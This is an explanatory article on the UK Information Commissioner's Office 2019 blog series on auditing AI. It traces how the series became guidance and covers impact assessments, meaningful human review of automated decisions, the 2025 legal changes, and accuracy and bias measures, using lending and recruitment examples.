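# The UK Information Commissioner's Office blog series on auditing AI (2019)

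## The series, its legal setting and what the ICO meant by an audit

Between March and October 2019, staff of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a series of blog posts about auditing artificial intelligence. They proposed a framework for checking whether organisations that use AI to process people's information comply with data protection law, and asked readers to comment on it. The ICO turned the posts into draft guidance in February 2020 and final guidance in July 2020. It revised the guidance in 2023 and still publishes it.

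The law behind the series is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation that took effect in May 2018. The UK has kept it since Brexit, with amendments, as the UK GDPR. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If a bank pays a software company to score its loan applicants, the bank is normally the controller and the company its processor. If the company also trains its own models on the applicants' data, it becomes a controller for that training.

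A controller needs a lawful ground for using personal data. It must treat people fairly and tell them what it is doing, keep to the purposes it has specified, hold only the data it needs for those purposes, keep that data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed. Under the principle of accountability, it must also be able to demonstrate that it does all this. Auditors rely on this duty more than any other. Individuals can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data erased. They can also challenge a decision that significantly affects them if it was solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved.

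Most of the posts are about machine learning. The ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, published in draft in February 2020, describes this as using computational techniques to build statistical models, typically from large quantities of data, which then classify or make predictions about new cases. For example, a lender might have records of the incomes and debts of 100,000 past borrowers, and of whether they repaid. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then enters a new applicant's details, and the model returns an estimated chance of default. Training uses the personal data of past borrowers, who may never learn of the model, and prediction uses the data of the applicant, who is affected by the score. As the ICO pointed out, insurers have made predictions of this kind since the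 nineteenth century, but computing has made it far easier to build complex models on much larger datasets.

### How the series ran

*ICO seeks expert input on AI regulation* (Jones) reports that the ICO appointed Reuben Binns as its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI in November 2018. On 18 March 2019, *A call for participation* (McDougall, 2019) announced that Binns would lead a team to develop the auditing framework. Simon McDougall, the ICO's executive director for technology policy and innovation, wanted the framework to give the ICO a method for its own audits and to inform guidance for everyone else. He promised a formal consultation paper by January 2020 and a final version by spring, and asked for views "at the very start of our thinking".

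Binns and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser, outlined the structure about a week later. Together they then wrote four of the posts on particular topics: *Automated Decision Making*, *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems*, *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems* and *Fully automated decision making AI systems*. Peter Brown joined them for *Known security risks exacerbated by AI*, and Andrew Paterson wrote *Privacy attacks on AI models* with Binns. Simon Reader, a senior policy officer, wrote *Data Protection Impact Assessments and AI* alone.

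McDougall closed the series in late October with *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, which lists the eleven topics in an appendix, without dates or authors and not quite in order of publication. The table below adds dates and authors where they are established. The date of the bias post comes from Inside Privacy's *ICO's Call for Input on Bias and Discrimination in AI Systems*, and the date of the post on privacy attacks comes from Reed Smith's *ICO Considers Security Risks And The Need For A New Legal Framework*. "By" marks the date of a repost or news report, such as SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* (2019), so the post itself may be slightly older.

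| No. | Topic in the appendix | Date in 2019 | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningful human reviews in non-solely automated AI systems | by 15 April | Binns, Gallo |
| 2 | How accurate an AI system's outputs are, and how to measure this | – | – |
| 3 | Known security risks exacerbated by AI | by 24 May | Binns, Brown, Gallo |
| 4 | Explaining AI decisions to the people they concern | – | – |
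| 5 | Human biases and discrimination in AI systems | 25 June | Binns, Gallo |
| 6 | Trade-offs | – | – |
| 7 | Privacy attacks on AI models | 12 September | Binns, Paterson |
| 8 | Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques | by 21 August | Binns, Gallo |
| 9 | Fully automated decisions: human intervention and other safeguards | by 8 August | Binns, Gallo |
| 10 | Data protection impact assessments | by 23 October | Reader |
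| 11 | Exercise of rights | – | – |

McDougall rightly called the contents of the posts "early thinking". The posts had no legal force. The ICO was trying ideas out in public, and it later dropped or reworded several of them.

### The two components, and the case against "zero tolerance"

*An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) divided the framework into a governance and accountability component and a set of AI-specific risk areas. The governance component covers the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with the law. The risk areas cover where AI may create or worsen a data protection problem, and suitable ways to manage each one. At the lender, a committee that approves every model and records its reasons is part of governance, while a test of whether the scoring model could leak past borrowers' records falls under a risk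 area.

The topic posts dealt mostly with the risk areas, and McDougall returned to governance at the end. He said boards, senior leaders and data protection officers (the staff who advise on and monitor an organisation's compliance) were accountable for understanding these risks and could not leave the matter to data scientists or engineers. He expected the effort to be proportionate to the risk.

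Organisations often told the ICO that they had no risk appetite for data protection, meaning that they would not knowingly accept any data protection risk in pursuit of their aims. McDougall thought this unachievable in practice, especially with AI, because organisations using it will often have to choose how to balance data protection requirements, such as accuracy and fairness. Some risk remains wherever they set the balance, so an organisation that refuses all risk might be unable to adopt AI at all. He wanted organisations to decide how much risk they would accept and to say so.

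Suppose the lender's model predicts badly for a small minority group because few of its members appear in the old records. Collecting more data on the group should improve the predictions, but the lender would then have to justify holding more personal data. It can reduce either risk but probably cannot eliminate both. Respondents to the 2020 consultation raised a very similar case.

The argument justifies accepting some risk, but not breaking the law. A lender may accept some chance that its model will misjudge people, but it may not hold data it doesn't need. McDougall's phrase "data protection risk" could cover both harm to individuals and the organisation's own legal liability. The ICO was more careful in the draft guidance. It called zero tolerance of risks to people's "rights and freedoms" unrealistic, added that the law does not demand it, and told organisations to meet their legal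 requirements in all cases. McDougall also assumes that being unable to adopt AI would be unacceptable. In the draft, however, the ICO warned that an organisation unable to reduce the risks sufficiently may have to stop the project.

### What a data protection impact assessment must contain

A controller must complete a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Reader listed three situations in which the GDPR calls for one: the use of innovative technology, large-scale processing of special category data (sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and religion), and automated decisions, profiling or the expected denial of a service. He wrote that AI that processes personal data would "usually" meet the test.

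The lender's DPIA would begin with a description of the processing, covering what data the lender collects and how sensitive they are, where the data flow, at what stage the model's output affects an applicant, and how large its margin of error is. The lender should also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, unless it has a good reason not to. Few of them could follow a full technical account, so Reader suggested keeping two versions, one for specialists and a plainer one explaining how the inputs relate to the outcome. If an outside supplier runs part of the system, the DPIA sets out who is responsible for what. Reader advised against filling the DPIA with long extracts from the supplier's manuals.

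Next the lender has to justify using the model at all. It needs proof that the model can do the job and evidence that no other reasonable means would. The availability of the technology is not a justification. The lender then weighs its own interests against those of applicants, including the harm that bias or error could do them, and considers whether applicants would expect a machine to assess them. If the model assists or replaces loan officers, the DPIA should record how the lender might compare the model's accuracy with theirs.

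Each risk gets a score or level for likelihood and severity, and Reader included risks beyond privacy. A model trained on a history of discriminatory lending could breach equality law, and a system that blocks online content could restrict free expression. The lender then records its safeguards and the remaining risk. If that risk is still high, the lender must consult the ICO before starting. The DPIA stays open to revision afterwards, since the mix of applicants may shift or people may change their behaviour in response to the system.

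Reader wanted the DPIA done at the earliest stage of a project, and the ICO kept that advice in the draft guidance. Academics who reviewed the draft in a journal article in early 2021 objected that nobody can say much about a model's margins of error before building a few models on the data. The objection seems fair, but treating the DPIA as a live document partly answers it, because the organisation can state in an early version what error it would tolerate and report in a later one what error it measured.

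A bigger dispute arose over when a DPIA is compulsory. Reader had written "usually", but the ICO told readers of the draft that they were "legally required to complete a DPIA" if their AI systems processed personal data, because AI was on the ICO's own list of high-risk processing. Respondents objected that the law requires no such thing. In its summary of the responses, the ICO conceded that not every use of AI on personal data is likely to create a high risk, which in substance returned it to Reader's "usually". It still thought the "vast majority" of such systems would need a DPIA, recommended one as good practice for any new project, and told organisations that decide against one to document how they reached that view.

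### What counts as an audit

Computer scientists often use "audit" to mean testing a system directly by feeding it chosen inputs and studying the outputs. The ICO uses the word in a sense closer to a financial audit. Its auditors check whether an organisation has suitable controls (measures that limit a risk) and can produce evidence that those controls operate. They examine the AI system itself only in some cases.

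The template for the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* describes how the ICO carries out an audit. Auditors read selected policies and procedures, interview selected staff and inspect selected records, on site, remotely or both. They tailor the scope to the organisation, particularly to whether it developed the AI, provides it as a service or bought it. They make a recommendation for each weakness and rate its priority as urgent, high, medium or low.

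The ICO has released control sheets that show what its auditors look for. Each entry lists a control, its objective, the risk if the control is missing, and documents that might prove it exists. Many entries set separate objectives for "buyers" and "builders" of AI. One control covers new versions of a system. The builder should keep its clients informed about how the system is changing and what that may mean for people's privacy, and the buyer should understand the effect on its own processing. Release notes and change logs would count as evidence. Auditors also watch for updates that come too often, which may mean that nobody is checking them properly before release.

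This method is better at finding that nobody tested a model for bias than at finding the bias itself. An organisation with excellent records and a poor model might do fairly well in such an audit. A disclaimer in the ICO's report template limits the findings to what came to the auditors' attention and warns against comparing one report with another. AI audits have still been useful to the ICO in practice, notably those of recruitment tools that it published in 2024.

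The ICO's powers come from the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements the GDPR in the UK. Section 129 allows consensual audits, and section 146 lets the ICO impose compulsory ones by issuing an assessment notice.

Some respondents to the 2020 consultation doubted that either power covered auditing algorithms themselves. The ICO replied that the Act lets it carry out various auditing and investigation activities, and that "in some cases" these include recovering and analysing evidence, "including the AI systems themselves". It did not cite a particular section or say which cases it had in mind. The ICO has kept this position since, and *About this guidance*, the introduction to the final guidance, repeats it almost word for word, alongside off-site checks, on-site tests and interviews.

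### From the draft to the current toolkit

The ICO (2020) opened its formal consultation on 19 February 2020, a little later than McDougall had planned, and extended the deadline from 1 April to 1 May because of the coronavirus pandemic. The draft framework's two outputs were a set of auditing tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigation and assurance teams, and the guidance, which included tables of risks and controls that organisations could use to audit themselves.

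The survey asked whether each section was well pitched, what people thought of the suggested controls, and whether they had practical examples. The ICO received 65 responses, 48 through the survey and 17 as separate documents, and called the reception generally positive. It is hard to conclude much more from the totals, because 30 responses came from unknown sectors, 20 from private organisations and only two from identified public bodies. The written criticisms are more informative. Several respondents could not tell whether the text described good practice or interpreted the law, and were troubled that ICO auditors would use it as a standard. The ICO responded by reserving "must" for legal obligations and "should" for good practice. It also dropped the term "trade-offs".

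The academics who reviewed the draft welcomed it as a milestone in AI governance, largely because it combined technical and organisational measures. Their main doubt was whether rights designed for data protection match the harms that AI can do, or whether the ICO was stretching an existing framework to cover a new subject. They also asked for a glossary, worked templates and a clearer statement of who in an organisation holds which duties, and they worried about the burden on small firms. The ICO added a glossary to the final text, but it was not really in a position to settle the main doubt because it can only enforce existing law.

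Hogan Lovells' *UK ICO issues new guidance on AI and data protection* dates the final guidance to 30 July, again later than planned. The ICO published a guide to its AI audits in 2022 and revised the guidance on 15 March 2023, after industry asked it to clarify what fairness requires. According to the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the revision added chapters on transparency and fairness, added an annex on fairness from framing a problem to retiring a system, and rearranged older material under the data protection principles.

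The framework now has a third output, a toolkit for organisations auditing their own AI. The ICO also includes AI in its wider data protection audit framework, where each entry names a control measure and the risk of going without it. For instance, the control in *Information security and integrity* is a thorough security assessment before an AI system goes into use. Entries also suggest ways to meet the ICO's expectations, and those in *Data minimisation* include checking that the features used to train a model are relevant and limited to its purpose. The audit framework keeps the 2019 idea of pairing risks with controls more or less intact.

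### The position in late 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO then put a notice on the guidance saying that it was under review and might change. By mid-2026 the notice on its introduction mentioned only that the Act's data protection provisions were all in force. The text itself shows little sign of a rewrite, since it still describes ICO25, a strategy launched in 2022, as the plan for "the next two years". Part of the 2023 fairness chapter deals with Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Act has replaced with more permissive rules on automated decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Some revision therefore looks necessary, but the guidance remains in use. In October 2026 the ICO included it in the list of existing guidance that its work on AI agents was building on, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November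 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

The guidance has never been a statutory code, and an organisation that ignores its good practice recommendations faces no penalty if it complies with the law in some other way. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that courts would have to take a statutory code into account in relevant proceedings, as would the ICO in enforcement.

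In 2025 the ICO promised such a code on AI and automated decision-making within a year, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In February 2026 it was working on the code but had no firm date, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare the code. It must cover good practice in developing and using these systems, and it must deal with children's data, as Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* notes.

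The ICO consulted from 31 March to 29 May 2026 on its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it says will inform the code. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November, and Rijo reports that the responses will also inform the code. The code had not been published by November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027.

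## When human review of an automated decision is meaningful

In 2019, Article 22 of the GDPR restricted solely automated decisions that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three exceptions. A lender could make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law authorised it, or if the applicant had given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the lender also had to let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. None of these conditions applied if a loan officer made the decision with help from a model.

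Lenders therefore had a reason to put a loan officer at the end of the process, even one who did very little. In the first of the topic posts, in April 2019, Binns and Gallo warned that a decision stayed within Article 22 if the person reviewing it had merely "rubber-stamped" it.

The posts deal with two kinds of human review. Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision before it takes effect, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. A lender that relies on involvement to avoid making solely automated decisions needs it in every decision. Human intervention is a person's review of a solely automated decision, and it happens only when the individual asks for it. The ICO's draft guidance used "meaningful human intervention" for both. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, now tells organisations not to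 confuse them.

### What a reviewer has to do

Binns and Gallo took their basic conditions for meaningful review from guidance already published by the ICO and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They must have real influence on the decision, including the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. They must also interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. A loan officer who sees only a score and an "accept" button would fail most of these conditions.

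The post added two risks that are greater in complex systems. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and stop questioning it. The other is a lack of interpretability, because a reviewer who cannot make sense of an output may start agreeing with it. Either can turn a system intended as decision support into a solely automated one.

Training alone would not prevent automation bias, so the ICO wanted organisations to address it when designing the system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the post's main proposal was to let reviewers see information that the system does not use. In recruitment, for example, the software might count a candidate's years of experience while the reviewer interviews the candidate and judges skills that an application form cannot capture. The ICO added in the draft that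 reviewers who saw only the system's own data were "arguably" not weighing other factors, so the decision might count as solely automated.

That seems too strict. An experienced underwriter can reread the same file and reach a different conclusion from the model's, and it would be odd to call that rubber-stamping. In its 2026 criteria, the ICO asks the reviewer to consider the data and factors behind the decision and does not list additional ones.

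Taylor Wessing's *ICO focuses on AI and biometric data* (2019) reports three questions from the post about interpretability: whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change if the inputs were different, identify the inputs that mattered most, and recognise when the output may be wrong. If the reviewer cannot, the organisation could add a tool such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation), which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases similar to the one under review. For a refused borrower, LIME might indicate that existing debt weighed more heavily than income. The ICO cautioned in the draft that LIME does not represent the system's actual logic and can mislead. The post also suggested showing a confidence score with each output, so that reviewers could spend more effort on doubtful cases. This helps less with unusual applicants, because a model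 can give a wrong output a high confidence score when the applicant is unlike anyone in its training data.

Reviewers also needed to know how often the system was wrong and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding it. Managers were to monitor how often reviewers accepted its outputs, and why. Data Protection Report doubted that all these conditions could be met with machine learning, and thought many such systems might have to count as solely automated even if their owners intended otherwise.

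### Contesting a fully automated decision

In August 2019 Binns and Gallo turned to systems that make decisions without human involvement. Even a highly accurate model will sometimes be wrong about an individual, and they gave two reasons to expect that many challenges to these decisions would be valid. The first is that the person may be an outlier, someone whose circumstances differ substantially from those of the people in the training data. For example, a lender's model trained on salaried employees may misjudge a freelance musician with a large but irregular income.

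The second is that the model's designers may have made a questionable choice, such as sorting ages into broad bands. With a band of 20–39, the model treats a 39-year-old exactly like a 20-year-old, while narrower bands could give the older applicant a very different result. People may not notice the problem until someone complains.

Binns and Gallo asked organisations to record every decision, whether the person requested intervention, expressed a view or contested it, and whether the decision changed as a result. If reviewers regularly reversed decisions, the organisation should fix the system, for instance by adding the corrected cases to the training data or collecting more data on the people it misjudged. If the mistakes were serious or frequent, it should act immediately and, if necessary, suspend the system. The post set no threshold for this. A fixed error rate would have suited few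 systems, but without one, an organisation reluctant to suspend a profitable system could delay for a long time.

The ICO's blog series also suggests that people may be unable to contest the decisions of a system that is too complex to explain. If a model combines hundreds of features in a non-linear way, an applicant may not know which variables or correlations to object to.

This is only partly right, because complexity is less of an obstacle to correcting facts than to challenging what the model infers from them. If the lender has recorded someone else's debt against an applicant, the applicant can prove the mistake with a bank statement, without understanding the model. A reviewer can also ignore the score and decide the case from scratch, although the lender then learns little about what went wrong. The claim is much stronger when the dispute is about the model's reasoning. No document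 can refute a prediction that a candidate will be a poor "fit" for a job, and a 39-year-old can't object to an age band without knowing that it exists.

### What people want explained

The ICO was already studying explanations in a separate project, Project ExplAIn. In 2018 the government had asked it and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to write practical guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (Hubbard, 2019) presented the project's interim findings on the auditing blog in June. The researchers had held industry roundtables and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence on a question and deliberate before giving their views.

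The jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare. They wanted to be able to challenge a decision about a job or a criminal case, learn from it and check that it had been fair. With a medical decision, they cared more about whether it was accurate than about why the system had made it. They expected an explanation from AI only where they would expect one from a person, and they wanted it to resemble a human one. Some roundtable participants asked whether AI should meet a higher standard, since people sometimes give misleading explanations to protect themselves or to placate the listener.

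Industry participants were generally confident that they could explain their systems technically. They worried more about cost, revealing trade secrets and people learning to game the systems. In February 2025, in a case that Rijo describes, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must put any claim of trade secrecy to a court or regulator instead of refusing to answer.

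Juries of this kind show what people think after some reflection, but not how widely the public shares a view. The finding about context is still useful because it ties the explanation to what the person wants to do with it. A rejected job applicant who wants to appeal needs the reasons in their own case, and a general description of the software would help little. The ICO planned to base its guidance on transparency, context and accountability, according to Covington & Burling's *ICO's Interim Report on Explaining AI* (2019). A year after the guidance was published, organisations told the ICO that its level of detail better suited larger organisations and that they wanted case studies, according to the ICO's *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*.

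### A recruiter with 500 applications

Suppose a recruiter receives 500 applications for one job, and software scores and ranks them. The recruiter reads the top 20 carefully, chooses five people to interview, and rejects the 480 lower-ranked applications without reading them.

The decisions about the top 20 probably had meaningful human involvement, if the recruiter had the authority to depart from the ranking. The other 480 decisions did not, because nobody considered those applications before the rejections took effect. Rejection by automated recruiting is a standard example of a significant decision. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, describes a similar case in which a company uses test scores to eliminate half its candidates without anyone considering their overall performance. The ICO called this unlawful unless one of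 the old exceptions applied.

The human review here is meaningful only if somebody actually read further down the list, and it is not enough that the recruiter was free to do so. A person chose the cut-off and clicked "reject", but choosing the cut-off did not involve looking at anyone's application, and the click only carried out what the ranking had determined.

Software that ranks applicants has to evaluate every one of them, even if a human has fixed the rule "take the top 20". This makes ranking different from a filter that merely enforces a rule. The ICO accepts that some filters make no decision of their own, and its *Key findings*, from its 2026 study of recruitment, gives the example of a yes/no question about the right to work in the UK.

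Reading the remaining 480 applications at three minutes each would take 24 hours. The ICO's draft guidance suggested that organisations work out in advance how long a meaningful review takes. Doing so here would have revealed the problem before the job was advertised. The recruiter could read a random 50 of the 480 to estimate how many good candidates the software misses. That would be worth doing, but the software would still have rejected the other 430 people without human involvement.

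The recruiter may have agreed with the software about nearly all of the top 20, but that is no evidence about the other 480 applicants. Even a high rate of agreement across all 500 would be hard to interpret. Suppose the software is right about 475 applicants and wrong about 25. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, but so would a careless one who overruled it on 25 applications picked at random. On average, the careless reviewer would correct only one or two errors and overturn 23 or 24 correct results. Agreement of 100% could come from a reviewer who approves everything without checking, or from a perfect reviewer of software that made no errors.

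The ICO's draft treated reviewers' routine agreement with the system as a warning sign. Such agreement counted as evidence of a solely automated decision only if the reviewers could not show that they had genuinely assessed the outputs. The draft also suggested "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading cases that should make a reviewer disagree with the system. This is a better test than the agreement rate because the organisation knows the right answer in advance.

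### Whether people can correct algorithms

All these controls assume that a well-trained reviewer with enough time will catch a useful share of the errors, which critics doubt. Human oversight had become central to regulating governments' use of algorithms around the world when Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that people often fail to correct an algorithm, and that their presence then makes a bad system look safe and gives its owner someone else to blame.

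The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, reached a similar conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It warned that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability. It cited a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. A hurried recruiter could well do worse than these specialists, who were doing their own job. The result covers only cases in which the AI was wrong, so it does not settle whether radiologists make more mistakes overall with AI than without it.

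Two British cases in the report show how this can happen outside a laboratory. In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the authority to make the final decision but seldom disagreed with the tool. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

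The EDPS wanted to keep human oversight. It recommended that organisations presume a system is acting autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and design their oversight accordingly. This presumption would have suited the ICO's 2019 framework, since it puts the burden on the organisation to show that its reviewers make a difference.

There is a reasonable case for keeping review. The evidence against it mostly concerns involvement, where someone checks a long series of outputs that are usually right. Intervention happens under better conditions because the reviewer sees fewer cases, knows that the person disputes the result and may have new information. The ICO's draft recruitment guidance gives the example of software that screens 20,000 applications with 99.9% accuracy. If all its errors are wrongful rejections, it may still eliminate about 20 suitable people. An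 employer could hardly find them by checking every application, but they can come forward if they know the criteria and have somewhere to appeal.

Intervention works only if people know that software rejected them and complain. The ICO acknowledged in the draft that reviewers can also introduce their own biases or need more personal data to do the job. Even so, a working appeal probably protects the 480 rejected applicants better than a recruiter who glances at each file for a few seconds.

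### The rule since February 2026

The UK has moved towards relying on appeals. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts into statute the idea that Binns and Gallo took from regulators' guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes scoring job applicants.

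Organisations no longer need one of the three old exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but they must have safeguards that give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use special category data remain more tightly limited. They require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

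The recruiter could therefore now lawfully let the software reject the 480 applicants, if it used no special category data, the safeguards were in place and the rest of data protection law was satisfied. That reduces the temptation to pretend that a person was involved, but some remains because the safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, opposed the change while it was before Parliament. In the briefing *The Data Use and Access Bill*, delli Santi (2025) argued that the bill removed important protections and that Article 22 rights should extend to partly automated decisions. Whether a decision was solely or partly automated would then have mattered much less, because people could have challenged it either way. The extension would also have placed new duties on every organisation that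 uses software to inform a significant decision, including those whose staff review the decision properly.

The ICO's interpretation is in draft guidance of March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
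- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record what they did. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. Designing the system does not count as review, because it happens long before there is a decision about anyone.

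The ICO's draft also turns the concern about unexplainable systems into a requirement that an organisation understand the rules or factors that influenced an automated decision well enough to explain them to the person concerned. The organisation must act on a challenge within a month, or three if the case is complex, but a hiring round can easily finish in that time. The ICO's draft recruitment guidance is stricter and tells employers to correct errors fast enough that candidates are not unfairly eliminated.

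The standard for meaningful review is not settled. In mid-November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Act also lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. For now, the ICO's audit toolkit remains close to the 2019 posts. The ICO's *Human review* attributes poor review to automation bias and lack of interpretability, and calls for manageable caseloads and a log of when and why reviewers override the system.

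### What the ICO found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers about automated recruitment. Its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers who use such tools are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them thought they were not, and told the ICO that the tools only supported hiring managers, who reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward.

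The ICO found that managers were unlikely to look at candidates who received low scores from an automated tool. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. Two candidates can therefore go through the same process with the same manager, but only the successful one gets a human decision.

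Because these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not mention such decisions. The ICO was more encouraged that many already had ordinary procedures for contesting hiring decisions, which they could adapt. It now expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

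The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO didn't audit them or study what happened to candidates. The report therefore cannot show how common the problem is or how many people it has harmed. Employers confident enough to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than others. The ICO also cited a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

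## Accuracy, bias and the trade-offs between them

A reviewer who has to catch a system's mistakes needs to know how often it makes them. Statistical accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct. Calling this just "accuracy" is confusing because the word already has a meaning in data protection law. The legal accuracy principle requires a controller to take all reasonable steps to ensure that personal data are not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and to correct or delete them if they are.

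The ICO's draft guidance of 2020 explained the difference between an inaccurate record and a wrong prediction. If a lender records an applicant's income as £20,000 when it is £30,000, the record is inaccurate and the applicant can have it corrected. If the lender's model predicts that she will repay and she then defaults, the lender has not recorded a false fact, provided it labelled the prediction as such. The ICO also wanted records to show which system produced an inference, and to flag inferences later found to be based on wrong data or a flawed model.

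An inaccurate model can be unlawful, because the fairness principle requires a system that makes inferences about people to be accurate enough for its purpose. The ICO did not set a minimum accuracy, and a sensible one would depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) repeats the ICO's explanation of this requirement almost unchanged.

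### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If 90% of the emails that reach an inbox are spam, a filter that labels every email as spam is 90% accurate but useless, because no genuine email gets through. The ICO used this example in the draft to show why organisations should look at two kinds of error separately. False positives are cases that the system wrongly labels as positive, such as genuine emails marked as spam, and false negatives are cases that it wrongly labels as negative, such as spam that it lets through.

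The draft recommended two further measures, precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of emails marked as spam that really are spam, and recall is the proportion of all spam that the filter catches. Neither would expose the useless filter, which has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%. The failure shows up only in the proportion of genuine emails it blocks, which is also 100%.

Which error matters more depends on how the system is used. When software selects candidates for interview, a false positive wastes some time, while a false negative denies a qualified person the chance of a job. The ICO told organisations to prioritise avoiding the more harmful errors.

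All these measures need a correct answer to compare the output with. A hospital can check a tumour detector against what later happened to its patients. Nobody can check in the same way whether a social media post is offensive, so a system that seems accurate at this may only be reproducing the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data. Accuracy can also decline over time, which is known as drift. If the skills needed for a job tend to change every two years, the ICO expects an employer to consider retraining its CV-scoring model at least that often.

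### Why a model might give women lower credit scores

In the June 2019 post, Binns and Gallo described a bank that tests its credit model and finds that it gives women lower scores than men. They offered two explanations.

One cause of bias the series described was unbalanced training data. If fewer women applied for loans in the past, the model will mostly learn the patterns that predict repayment by men. This makes its predictions for women less reliable, but not necessarily lower. They become too low if the model treats something as a sign of default when it isn't one for women. For example, part-time work might be associated with default among the men in the data but not among the women. A model trained mostly on men's records could then give a lower score to every woman who works part-time, even if the women in the records repaid more often than the men.

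The other explanation was past discrimination. If prejudiced loan officers rejected women more often, a model trained on their records is likely to do the same. This applies most directly to a model that learns to imitate past approvals. The bank in the post has records of whether borrowers repaid, but none for the women it wrongly rejected. Much of the harm from past discrimination there would come from having too few women in the data.

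Deleting the column for sex would not solve either problem, because features such as occupation can act as proxies for sex. Binns and Gallo suggested adding data on women or removing some on men, correcting the historical data, changing the learning process, or adjusting the finished model. The bank could also train a separate model for each sex, but they warned that this might break discrimination law, as with charging men and women different car insurance premiums. They wanted the board to approve the approach, and the bank to decide in advance how far results could drift before it stopped using the model.

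### Three families of fairness measure

The bank needs a measurable definition of fairness to know whether any of this has worked. Binns and Gallo divided the available definitions into three groups.

Anti-classification means the model ignores protected characteristics. Stricter versions also exclude their proxies, such as attendance at a single-sex school. Removing every proxy may leave little that predicts repayment, and the bank may need more data to find out which features are proxies.

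A model meets outcome parity if different groups receive positive outcomes equally often, and error parity if they are affected by errors equally often. The bank can check error parity separately for false positives and false negatives. The post referred to equal "numbers" of outcomes and errors, but the comparison has to be between rates unless the groups are the same size.

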